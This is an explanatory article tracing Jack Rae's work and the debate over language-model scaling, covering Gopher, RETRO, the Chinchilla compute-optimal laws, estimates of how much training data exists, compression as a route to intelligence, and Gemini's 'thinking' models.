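# Jack Rae on whether scaling continues: pretraining, data and progress

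## Gopher and the case for larger models, to 2021

Jack Rae is an AI researcher who works on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind modern chatbots. He has a PhD in computer science from University College London and spent eight years at DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, where he led the research group on large language models. These details come from a biography in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023), which was sent out before Rae gave a talk. In July 2022 he announced a move to OpenAI, according to IQ.wiki's *Jack Rae*. He later co-led pretraining for Google's Gemini models and then led their "thinking" work, and AI Engineer's *Jack Rae*, a conference speaker page, now lists him at Meta.

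Much of this work concerns whether capability keeps rising as developers add compute, data and parameters. In December 2021, Rae's DeepMind team reported that it did for most abilities, with a large exception for mathematics and logic.

### What goes into a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters (N) is the usual measure of a model's size. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens in training. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model works through a huge body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the average error in these predictions. Lower loss means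 better prediction and also better compression, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

Training compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations, depends on the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, add these up to 6N operations per token, so a whole run takes C ≈ 6ND. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × 1.4 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 2.5 × 10²¹. Gopher, which is 200 times as large and was trained on the same amount of text, needed 200 times the compute, or about 5 × 10²³ operations.

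### The belief of 2020

The paper by Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, set the terms on which laboratories thought about this trade. They trained many Transformers (the network design behind nearly all large language models), from a few hundred parameters up to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve. With plenty of data, it followed

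L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. That is a small gain, and each further one costs twice as much as the last, but the trend held over six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered: at equal parameter counts, very different depths and widths changed the loss by only a few percent.

A developer with a fixed compute budget still has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that as compute (C) increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Their reason was that larger models learned more from each token, so the best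 use of compute was to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

They also noticed that their formulas could not hold forever. Data grew so slowly under this recipe that the predicted loss would eventually drop below what so little data could support. They estimated that this would happen near 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of compute (one such unit is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), give or take an order of magnitude, and described that point as still many orders of magnitude away. By the 6ND rule, Gopher used about 5,800 of those units, already more than half the estimated compute limit.

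### Gopher

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, describe six Transformers with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, the largest of which is Gopher. They trained all six on 300 billion tokens from the same collection, MassiveText, so differences between the models reflect size and the compute that goes with it. Rae is the first of eighty authors, and the findings are the team's joint work.

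OpenAI's GPT-3, the model to beat, had 175 billion parameters and, like Gopher, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Relative to GPT-3, DeepMind put all of its extra compute into parameters, an even more lopsided split than Kaplan recommended. DeepMind had plenty more text available, since MassiveText held about 2.35 trillion tokens and it trained Gopher on roughly an eighth of them. Rae's group reversed this choice the next year with Chinchilla.

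The team tested the models on 152 tasks. Twenty measured text prediction. The rest were multiple-choice questions, where the option the model rated most probable was taken as its answer. Published results from other language models existed for 124 of the tasks, and Gopher beat the best of them on 100. On MMLU, a set of 57 exams from high-school chemistry to clinical knowledge, it averaged 60.0%, against 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts (guessing gives 25%). In September 2021, professional forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2022 would be 57.1%. According to Rae's 2023 biography, Gopher halved the gap to human-level performance on "a suite of exams". If the suite is MMLU, that overstates the gain, since Gopher closed about 16 of the 46 points between GPT-3 and the experts. Later models have scored far higher than Gopher.

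Other developers already had models with more parameters than Gopher. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, lists one from Google with 1.6 trillion and one from Alibaba with 10 trillion. Such counts can be misleading because a "mixture of experts" model uses only part of its network on any given token, so the 6ND rule does not apply to its full parameter count. Rae and colleagues note that Google's 1.7-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer took less compute than Gopher.

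### What size improved, and what it did not

The comparison within the Gopher family is better evidence about scaling than the comparison with rival models. Rae and colleagues compared the 280-billion-parameter model with the best of the five smaller ones on every task. The largest model did better by a relative margin of more than 25% on 79 tasks and by a smaller margin on 57. On the remaining 16 it did the same or worse.

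Reading comprehension showed the most striking jump. On RACE-h, a set of high-school reading exams, the models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27.2%, 26.0% and 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Gopher scored 71.6%, slightly above the 69.4% of paid online workers but well short of the 94.2% ceiling for humans on unambiguous questions. Scores in medicine, science, the humanities and general knowledge also rose a lot.

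Larger models also got better at fact-checking. Given a claim without evidence, they were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from those that the available evidence couldn't settle. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models could draw on more facts but had not yet formed a deeper understanding of misinformation.

Performance on mathematics and logic improved little with scale. On high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, Gopher scored below some of the smaller models in the same family. Gains on common-sense tasks were also modest, partly because the small models already did fairly well on them. For some kinds of mathematical and logical problem, the team wrote, "it is unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

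They offered two explanations and did not choose between them. The first lies in the training objective. A model earns lower loss for predicting text of every sort, and it is easier to learn many associations between facts than to compress mathematics. On this view more size mostly buys more knowledge. The second explanation is kinder to scaling: once a model is good enough at everything else, its poor grasp of reasoning becomes the bottleneck, and reasoning abilities then emerge at sizes beyond Gopher's. Nothing in the experiment could separate the two, because Gopher was the largest model in it. (Reinforcement learning, the remedy that Rae later worked on at Google, changes the objective as well as adding compute.)

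Another weakness of the design was that it included no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a factor of almost 40. The team could also train Gopher only once. The RACE scores show that reading comprehension appeared somewhere in that gap, but not whether it appeared gradually or all at once.

"This is not an area that has plateaued," Rae told reporters at a press briefing on the day of publication, according to The Verge's *DeepMind tests the limits of large AI language systems with 280-billion-parameter model* (2021). Some of the model's failures came from poor comprehension of what it was reading, and he expected these to improve "with more data and scale". He said that no one at DeepMind, himself included, expected scale to solve others, such as repeating stereotypes or being coaxed into falsehoods. These would need further kinds of training, such as feedback from human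 users. In the remarks The Verge printed, he did not say which group mathematics belonged to, so the recorded pessimism about mathematics is the team's. His colleague Oriol Vinyals was more guarded about the whole approach, telling Kahn that DeepMind did not think "language or scale is the only way to go".

### The part that data played

Rae and colleagues sensibly concluded that Gopher's lead on high-school reading exams depended on both its size and its training text. Gopher scored 71.6%, while Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion parameters, nearly twice as many, scored 47.9%, so size alone does not explain the result. (Megatron-Turing NLG did slightly better than Gopher on three common-sense tests.) Smaller Gopher models trained on the same text failed the exams, so the text was not enough by itself either.

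MassiveText combined web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. Books made up 27% of the text the models were trained on, against 16% for GPT-3, which may be why Gopher did especially well at predicting books and articles. Another 48% came from the team's own web collection, which they cleaned with simple rules. They discarded pages with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, pages on which over 90% of lines began with a bullet point, and pages without at least two of eight very common English words. They also removed pages with too much repeated text. Then, to reduce duplication, when two documents shared most of their 13-token sequences, the team deleted one at random.

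To see whether the cleaning helped, the researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples taken after successive stages and measured their loss on three other sets of text. The quality rules reduced the loss greatly, and deduplication reduced it substantially further. After every stage had been applied, models trained on the collection had lower loss on all three sets than models trained on two standard web datasets, OpenWebText and C4. The researchers suspect that such small samples understate the benefit of deduplication, since a larger collection contains more duplicates. None of these gains required a larger model, and in their conclusion the researchers attribute Gopher's advance to both data quality and scale.

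### RETRO: looking facts up

Rae's team called the plain Transformer "likely a transitory stage" and wrote that further progress would require either more energy and compute or more efficient designs. They had tried one such design, training networks with most of their connections missing, but it had not made training more efficient overall.

Another attempt went better, and DeepMind published it on the same day. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), with Rae among the senior authors, start from the observation that extra parameters let a model do more computation on each token and also give it more room to memorise its training text. A model that could look text up would need less of that room. Rae had worked on a related idea in his early research, which dealt with neural networks that read from and write to large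 external memories.

Their system, RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), works as follows:

- The team cut a vast body of text into chunks of 64 tokens. A separate, fixed network turned each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the database stores every chunk together with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document.
- RETRO divides the text it is working on into chunks of the same length. For each one, it finds the stored chunks with the most similar numbers. A search through two trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds.
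- While predicting the next chunk, the model can draw on the passages it has just found, including how they continued.

In tests, the database held 1.75 trillion tokens, several times the number used to train Gopher. The largest RETRO model had 7.5 billion parameters, about 1/25 as many as GPT-3, and performed comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile, a standard collection of prediction tests. In a blog post of the same title, Borgeaud and colleagues report that this RETRO model beat Gopher on 9 of the Pile's 16 datasets. Retrieval helped about as much as having ten times as many parameters, and the benefit did not shrink as the models grew from roughly 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

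RETRO's results came partly from finding test passages in its database and copying them. On one Wikipedia-based test its scores were implausibly good, which the RETRO paper attributes partly to overlap. The researchers therefore also scored the models only on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their nearest match in the training text. RETRO still won on these passages, but by a smaller margin.

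A second advantage of retrieval was that it could supply new information, which adding parameters could not do. With RETRO, a developer can add new documents to the database, which costs orders of magnitude less than training a model again. Gopher confidently named Naomi Osaka when asked who won the women's US Open in 2021. The winner was Emma Raducanu, but the team had collected Gopher's web text in November 2020, so it did not contain the answer. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), in *Language modelling at scale*, list such confident falsehoods among the failures that persisted at every model size.

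RETRO also had clear limits. On Natural Questions, a test of factual question answering, it reached 45.5%, up from 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval, but specialised systems had already passed 50%. On the Pile's mathematics problems, Borgeaud and colleagues found no gain over the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. Retrieval offered a way to get the knowledge that Gopher had gained from its size without training such a large model, but it did not help with the reasoning that size had also failed to improve.

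## Chinchilla and compression: data becomes the limit, 2022–2023

Three months after publishing Gopher, DeepMind concluded that it had made the model about four times too large. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how a developer with a fixed training budget should divide it between parameters and tokens. They concluded that the model should be much smaller and trained on much more text, and they trained Chinchilla to test this. Rae is one of the paper's 22 authors, and his 2023 biography, which Fu sent out, lists the paper among the work of the group he led.

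### Finding the best split

The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of various fixed sizes, with four runs of different lengths for each size. At 1,500 levels of compute, they then picked out the run with the lowest loss and noted its parameters and tokens.
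- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each, so that a larger model got fewer tokens. Plotted against model size, the loss forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget.
- They fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs.

According to these three methods, the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, and the best number of tokens as C^0.50, C^0.51 and C^0.54. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore roughly triple both parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had put the exponents at 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens. At Gopher's compute budget, the best model would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. The first two methods imply about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

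Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the loss is lowest when the decline ends as the run does. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need more tokens than they did, which made the need for tokens appear to grow slowly with budget. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many with under 100 million parameters.

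### The formula

The third method uses the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Even a perfect model can't predict every word with certainty, and E measures that uncertainty. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the runs.

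Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, refitted the constants to data they recovered from one of DeepMind's graphs. They got

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the third by about 22%. Since the two terms shrink at nearly the same rate, the most efficient way to lower their sum is to keep them about equal, which means increasing parameters and tokens together.

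For Gopher, the formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, for a loss of 2.00. For Chinchilla, the penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, for a loss of 1.97. Shrinking the model raised the loss by 0.031, but the extra text lowered it by 0.057.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
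| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (57 exams) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| RACE-h (reading) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Natural Questions (facts, from memory) | 28.2% | 35.5% |

Chinchilla's training run used slightly more compute than Gopher's by the 6ND rule, but Hoffmann and colleagues counted operations in more detail and treat the two budgets as equal. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. It also needs about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher because it has a quarter of the parameters.

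Other differences between the models complicate the comparison. The team also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the way text is split into tokens and the mix of sources, and they note that the new optimiser improved results. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material, so the team gave less weight to its lower loss on the Pile than to its exam scores. They also had only two large runs, with none at intermediate scales. I don't think any of this could account for gains of seven to eleven points on so many tests, and the 400 smaller runs support the same conclusion.

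Mathematics and logic were again the weak spot. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU exams, including college mathematics and formal logic. On BIG-bench it did worse on four of 62 tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Results on single tasks are noisy, but training on more text, like adding parameters, did not reliably improve performance in mathematics and logic.

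### How much text is there?

Chinchilla made better models possible immediately, but it also meant future models would need much more data. If the number of training tokens D is 20 times the number of parameters N, then compute is C = 6ND = 120N², so parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute. A run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute needs 10 times its tokens, or 14 trillion, which is about six times everything in MassiveText. A run with 10,000 times the compute needs 100 times the tokens, or 140 trillion, whereas Kaplan's rule would have required only about 12 times as many.

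Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, another Epoch AI study, estimate how much public human text exists. In the updated version, they start from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They reduce this estimate because only 10% to 40% of web text, after the removal of duplicates, is good enough to train on without much loss of performance. They then multiply it by up to five because developers can train on the same text several times. The result is an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

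14 trillion tokens is a small fraction of the effective stock, and 140 trillion is about a third of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, or about 80,000 times Chinchilla's compute, would use the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to happen between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, if datasets kept growing about 2.4-fold a year.

These figures are uncertain. At the low end of the interval, the entire indexed web, including low-quality text, holds less than the 140 trillion tokens of the larger run. The estimate also leaves out private text, images and video, and Villalobos and colleagues think synthetic data and better data efficiency might sustain progress. The limit they describe applies to one training approach, in which each larger model needs proportionally more human text.

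### Checks on the 20-to-1 rule

DeepMind's third method contained a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that its published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had used 20, which the other two methods supported. The published margin of error was also so small that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify, and DeepMind had done fewer than 500.

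They found two causes. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best constants. One of DeepMind's authors confirmed this. DeepMind's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to shift the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. With both problems fixed, the third method also gives about 20 tokens per parameter. The replication therefore corrected the formula and strengthened the evidence for the rule, though with wider margins of error than DeepMind had reported. The replication used 240 data points read from the colours of a graph, which adds some noise.

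Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem with DeepMind's paper. Its parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same network designs. They refitted the scaling law with three versions of the counts, and each gave a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but left it constant as compute grew. Adding a fixed number to every count, or inflating small models while shrinking large ones, made the best ratio rise or fall with compute.

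That second result matters for extrapolation. Researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back, and including them is much like adding a constant. This difference in counting also partly explains why Kaplan's and DeepMind's results differ. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla. That seems right for compute budgets near those DeepMind tested, but a slight tilt would add up at thousands of times the compute.

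A better formula may also replace Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative. On one large set of runs, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's for models larger than those used in the fit, but the two had nearly the same error on the furthest extrapolations.

### Training past 20 tokens per parameter

Even if the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is correct, it only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of using the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A developer who expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model for longer, a practice known as overtraining. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 7B on about 860.

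*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to models that make many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 5% chance per attempt becomes 75% over 27 attempts. Each attempt takes about 2N operations per token, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts and colleagues add a term for k to the Chinchilla formula and look for the best N, D and k together.

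They fitted this to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. One comparison tested two models with the same training and answering budgets on predicting the last word of a passage. A model with 455 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, could make two attempts within the answering budget and succeeded 27.3% of the time. One with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, could make 27 attempts and succeeded 49.9% of the time. Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, and they still did better after further training on three of them, even though they are harder to adapt.

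This is good evidence that 20 tokens per parameter is the wrong target for models that will sample many answers. It is weaker evidence about "thinking" models, which mostly write one long chain of reasoning, because Roberts and colleagues tested only separate attempts. Their measure also counts a success if any attempt is right, which is useful only when someone can identify the correct one. The models were tiny by current standards, and on some tasks both scores were close to zero.

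Overtraining makes the data problem worse. With Chinchilla's compute and Gemma's ratio of tokens to parameters, a developer would train a model of about 11 billion parameters on about 9 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

### "Compression for AGI"

On 27 February 2023, Rae, by then at OpenAI, gave a Stanford seminar talk titled "Compression for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In the abstract that Fu circulated, he argues that large models are beginning to confirm a hypothesis, more than 70 years old, that statistical models learn more general capabilities from their data when they compress it better. He also describes large language models as "state-of-the-art lossless compressors", meaning that the original text can be recovered exactly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that cites a recording of the talk, lists "compression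 for AGI" as one of several influential ideas in deep learning theory.

The link between prediction and compression is much older than the talk. In *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, lecture slides from Tsinghua University, Li explains how any next-token predictor can compress text. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. The sender keeps the actual token's share, divides it in the same way for the second token, and so on. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text. Unlikely tokens leave a narrower interval, which takes more bits to specify. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 adds ten.

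A token to which the model assigns probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits to the compressed file, and that number is also the model's loss on the token. The total loss over a text is therefore the length of the compressed file, to within a bit or two.

The receiver needs the same predictions to decode the file. Sending a trained model would be expensive, since Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A method called prequential coding avoids this:

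- Sender and receiver start with the same training program and the same untrained model.
- The sender encodes the first batch of text with that model's poor predictions, and the receiver decodes it.
- Both train their copies on the batch, which leaves them with identical, slightly better models. They then repeat the process with the next batch.

At the end, the receiver has all the text and the trained model, although the sender never transmitted the parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the length of this code as the sum of the losses during training, which is the area under the loss curve, plus small overheads for the starting values, the network design and the training algorithm. For Chinchilla, a loss of 1.97 is about 2.8 bits per token, so 1.4 trillion tokens would take up roughly 500 gigabytes, compared with about 5.6 terabytes as plain text. The true figure would be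 somewhat higher because the loss was higher early in training.

This way of counting favours large models because prequential coding leaves the parameters out of the file. Extra parameters require more compute but add nothing to the file. If the file had to contain them, a bigger model would eventually make it longer for any fixed text.

The file can leave out the parameters because the high losses early in training already add what the model learns to the file's length. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) made this argument informally and used the method to compress the labels of a set of handwritten digits to about 2% of their original length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved a version of it, showing that the extra length from learning during training puts an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters. The total must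 include the length of the training program, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out, because otherwise a developer could hide the answers in the program.

On this view, lower loss is worth pursuing for its own sake. The model predicts each new token before training on it, so it can't shorten the file by memorising that token. It has to find patterns that carry over to text it hasn't seen. Li connects this to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory, in which the shortest program that reproduces the observations so far also gives the best predictions of what comes next. The area under the curve is also smaller when a model learns faster. If two models reach the same final loss, the one that got there on less text has compressed the data better, so data efficiency is part of the goal.

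*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) gives some evidence that compression and ability are linked. It finds that models that need fewer bits per character of text tend to score higher on benchmarks, with correlations between bits and score of −0.95 for a trivia test and −0.89 for MMLU. But not every ability improves with compression. Chinchilla compressed every part of the Pile better than Gopher and still did worse at college mathematics and formal logic.

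Li accepts the compression argument when it is applied to learning from data that someone has already collected, but not as a full explanation of intelligence. He argues that compression doesn't explain what drives an agent to explore the world or search for a proof, and he thinks reward explains this better. He is criticizing the version of the argument made by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, but the objection applies equally to Rae's.

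Rae may have seen the difficulty himself. In the abstract he mentions "persistent limitations" on the way to optimal compression, but he doesn't name them. The abstract doesn't show whether he already thought that some of the information a capable system needs can't be observed and compressed, or whether his later turn to reinforcement learning began with this talk.

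## Gemini and the "scaling wall" debate, 2023 to mid-2025

Rae returned to Google after OpenAI to work on pretraining for Gemini, though IQ.wiki gives no date for his return. By the time Google published its first technical report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), in December 2023, it treated the Chinchilla method of Hoffmann and colleagues as ordinary practice. It used the method to choose the number of training tokens for its largest models and deliberately overtrained the smaller ones on "significantly more tokens". The report doesn't disclose the token counts, so outsiders can't work out the ratios of tokens to parameters.

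The report also describes data quality as an important factor. Gopher's team had cleaned web pages with simple rules, and Google added classifiers, models that score the quality of a document. The Gemini team tested mixtures of sources on smaller models before choosing one, and raised the share of domain-relevant material towards the end of training. Besides text and code, the data included images, audio and video. The team called the best mixture an open question and gave no figures for how much any of these steps helped. These are Google's statements, and few of Rae's own views on pretraining from this period are on the public record.

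### The reports of a wall

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that AI companies were disappointed by their very large pretraining runs. According to the newsletter Towards AI, The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than the company had hoped. Other reports described disappointment inside Google about Gemini 2.0, which was due a month later. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to release it.

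Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a journalist's analysis from the same week, treated this as a significant admission because Sutskever was perhaps the most influential believer in scaling. In December, at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever argued that compute keeps growing as hardware improves and companies build bigger clusters, but there is only one internet. "Pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, a line that Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* used as a heading. His argument follows from the Chinchilla result that each larger model needs proportionally more text.

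The press reports relied heavily on leaks, and none of the companies published the losses from its disappointing runs. Without those figures, "scaling has hit a wall" could mean either that the loss stopped falling as predicted, or that it fell as predicted but the improvement was no longer worth the money. A run can follow the scaling law exactly and still disappoint. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, split between model size and data in the recommended way, would have a loss of about 1.92 instead of 1.97. The formula doesn't predict whether customers would notice the difference. The drop from Gopher to Chinchilla was only about half as large, yet Chinchilla did much better on most tests.

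Understanding AI cited pricing as indirect evidence. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription for the strongest version of o1, its first reasoning model. Understanding AI reasoned that OpenAI could also have charged a premium for Orion if it had been impressive, and that Anthropic could have done the same with Opus. That is a fair inference about value for money, but a company may also hold back a large model because it lacks the chips to run it for many users. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argues instead that pretraining is only one part of building a model, so a plateau there would not by itself stop progress.

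Rae's direct replies are hard to establish. The slogan "deep learning is hitting a wall" comes from a March 2022 essay by Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the approach. According to IQ.wiki, Rae has often posted about the slogan in a celebratory tone on particular dates. IQ.wiki doesn't quote the posts, so its account leaves unclear what he thought of Sutskever's argument about data.

On 17 March 2025 Rae appeared with Noam Shazeer on the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *Google Researchers Noam Shazeer and Jack Rae on Scaling Test-time Compute* (2025), whose full title includes "Reactions to Ilya & AGI". Shazeer co-invented the Transformer and co-led Gemini until he left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The episode notes list twelve minutes on "Test Time Compute and Data Efficiency" but don't give either guest's opinion. Rae's clearest response came three months later,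 when he said he thought the bottleneck had been the amount of computation a model could do before it answered.

### Thinking as more computation per question

In *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, a conference talk from June 2025, Rae tells the history of language models as a series of bottlenecks. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a model from hand-calculated statistics about which word follows which. To improve it he needed digital text and modern computers. Google had both by the 2000s and trained similar models on trillions of tokens, but these could use only a few preceding words, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion triples.

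Recurrent neural networks avoided this by carrying a running summary of the text so far. The summary had a fixed size, so it lost detail. Attention, the mechanism the Transformer relies on, solved that problem by keeping a representation of every earlier token and combining the relevant ones when needed.

By 2024, in Rae's account, the remaining bottleneck was that chatbots had to start answering immediately. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so once a model with 70 billion parameters has processed the question, it does about 140 billion operations to produce the first token of its answer. It does the same amount for a trivial question as for a very hard one. A larger model does more for every question, but Rae thought users might want a thousand or a million times as much computation for a hard or valuable problem.

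A thinking model gets around this by writing intermediate text before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, which creates a loop. Ten thousand tokens of thinking allow about ten thousand times as much computation before the answer begins, or 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations in this example. The model can also learn how long to continue, so it can use less computation on easy questions.

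Google uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the loop. After pretraining, the model attempts many tasks and gets a positive or negative reward depending on whether it solves them. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of thinking that led to correct answers. The reward doesn't specify what good reasoning looks like, and Rae recalls the team wasn't sure such a vague signal would work. He showed an early trace in which a model proposed a formula for a number puzzle, tested it, found it failed and tried something else.

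In an April 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Scaling "Thinking"*, Rae said that Google assembled its groups on thinking in September or October 2024, had exciting results within about a month and released an experimental model in December. The work therefore began before the November press reports. It built on Google's earlier use of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and Google had already shipped models trained that way.

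### Do the gains multiply?

Rae presents thinking as an addition to pretraining. Google can scale data and model size in pretraining, the quality and diversity of human feedback in post-training (the stages that follow pretraining), and now the computation spent on each answer. He says investing in all of these has "kind of a multiplicative effect". If he is right, a better pretrained model gains more from thinking than a worse one, and pretraining remains worthwhile even when its own gains look small. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, his colleague Oriol Vinyals credited both better pretraining and better post-training, according to the investor Tunguz.

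The evidence in the talk is weaker than the claim. One chart plots scores in mathematics, code and science against test-time compute on a logarithmic scale. Scores rise with compute from Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, a model without thinking that Google released in December 2024, to the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these models also differ in other ways, as noted in the conference's write-up of the talk, so the chart can't isolate the effect of thinking. To test for multiplication, Google would need to give a weaker and a stronger pretrained model the same range of thinking budgets and compare how much each improved. It would also need to specify which quantity multiplies, since test scores can't exceed 100%.

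Rae's figures for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest for top high-school students, come closer to isolating the effect. He said that in January 2025 the best model's performance had been negligible. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about the 50th percentile of human participants, and about the 65th with Deep Think, a mode that runs several long chains of reasoning in parallel and combines them. Deep Think uses 2.5 Pro as its base, so the additional gain of about 15 points came from how it uses extra computation on each problem, not from a new pretraining run. Rae didn't specify how much computation it used or how the proofs were graded. Even so, the results were a large improvement on Gopher's weak mathematics in 2021.

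Longer thinking is slower and more expensive, and Rae conceded that Google's models sometimes overthink. Google let developers set a thinking budget, which gave them finer control over the tradeoff between cost and quality than choosing among a few model sizes.

### Smooth progress and sudden attention

In April, Rae was asked why reinforcement learning had suddenly started to work across the industry. He replied that it hadn't been sudden. Google's internal measures had shown "almost like scarily predictable improvement", and he had seen the same pattern in pretraining. No one knows in advance which changes to a training recipe will help, but those that do add up to a steady trend. The public notices when a model crosses a threshold of usefulness. He thought many people noticed with the technical report on R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

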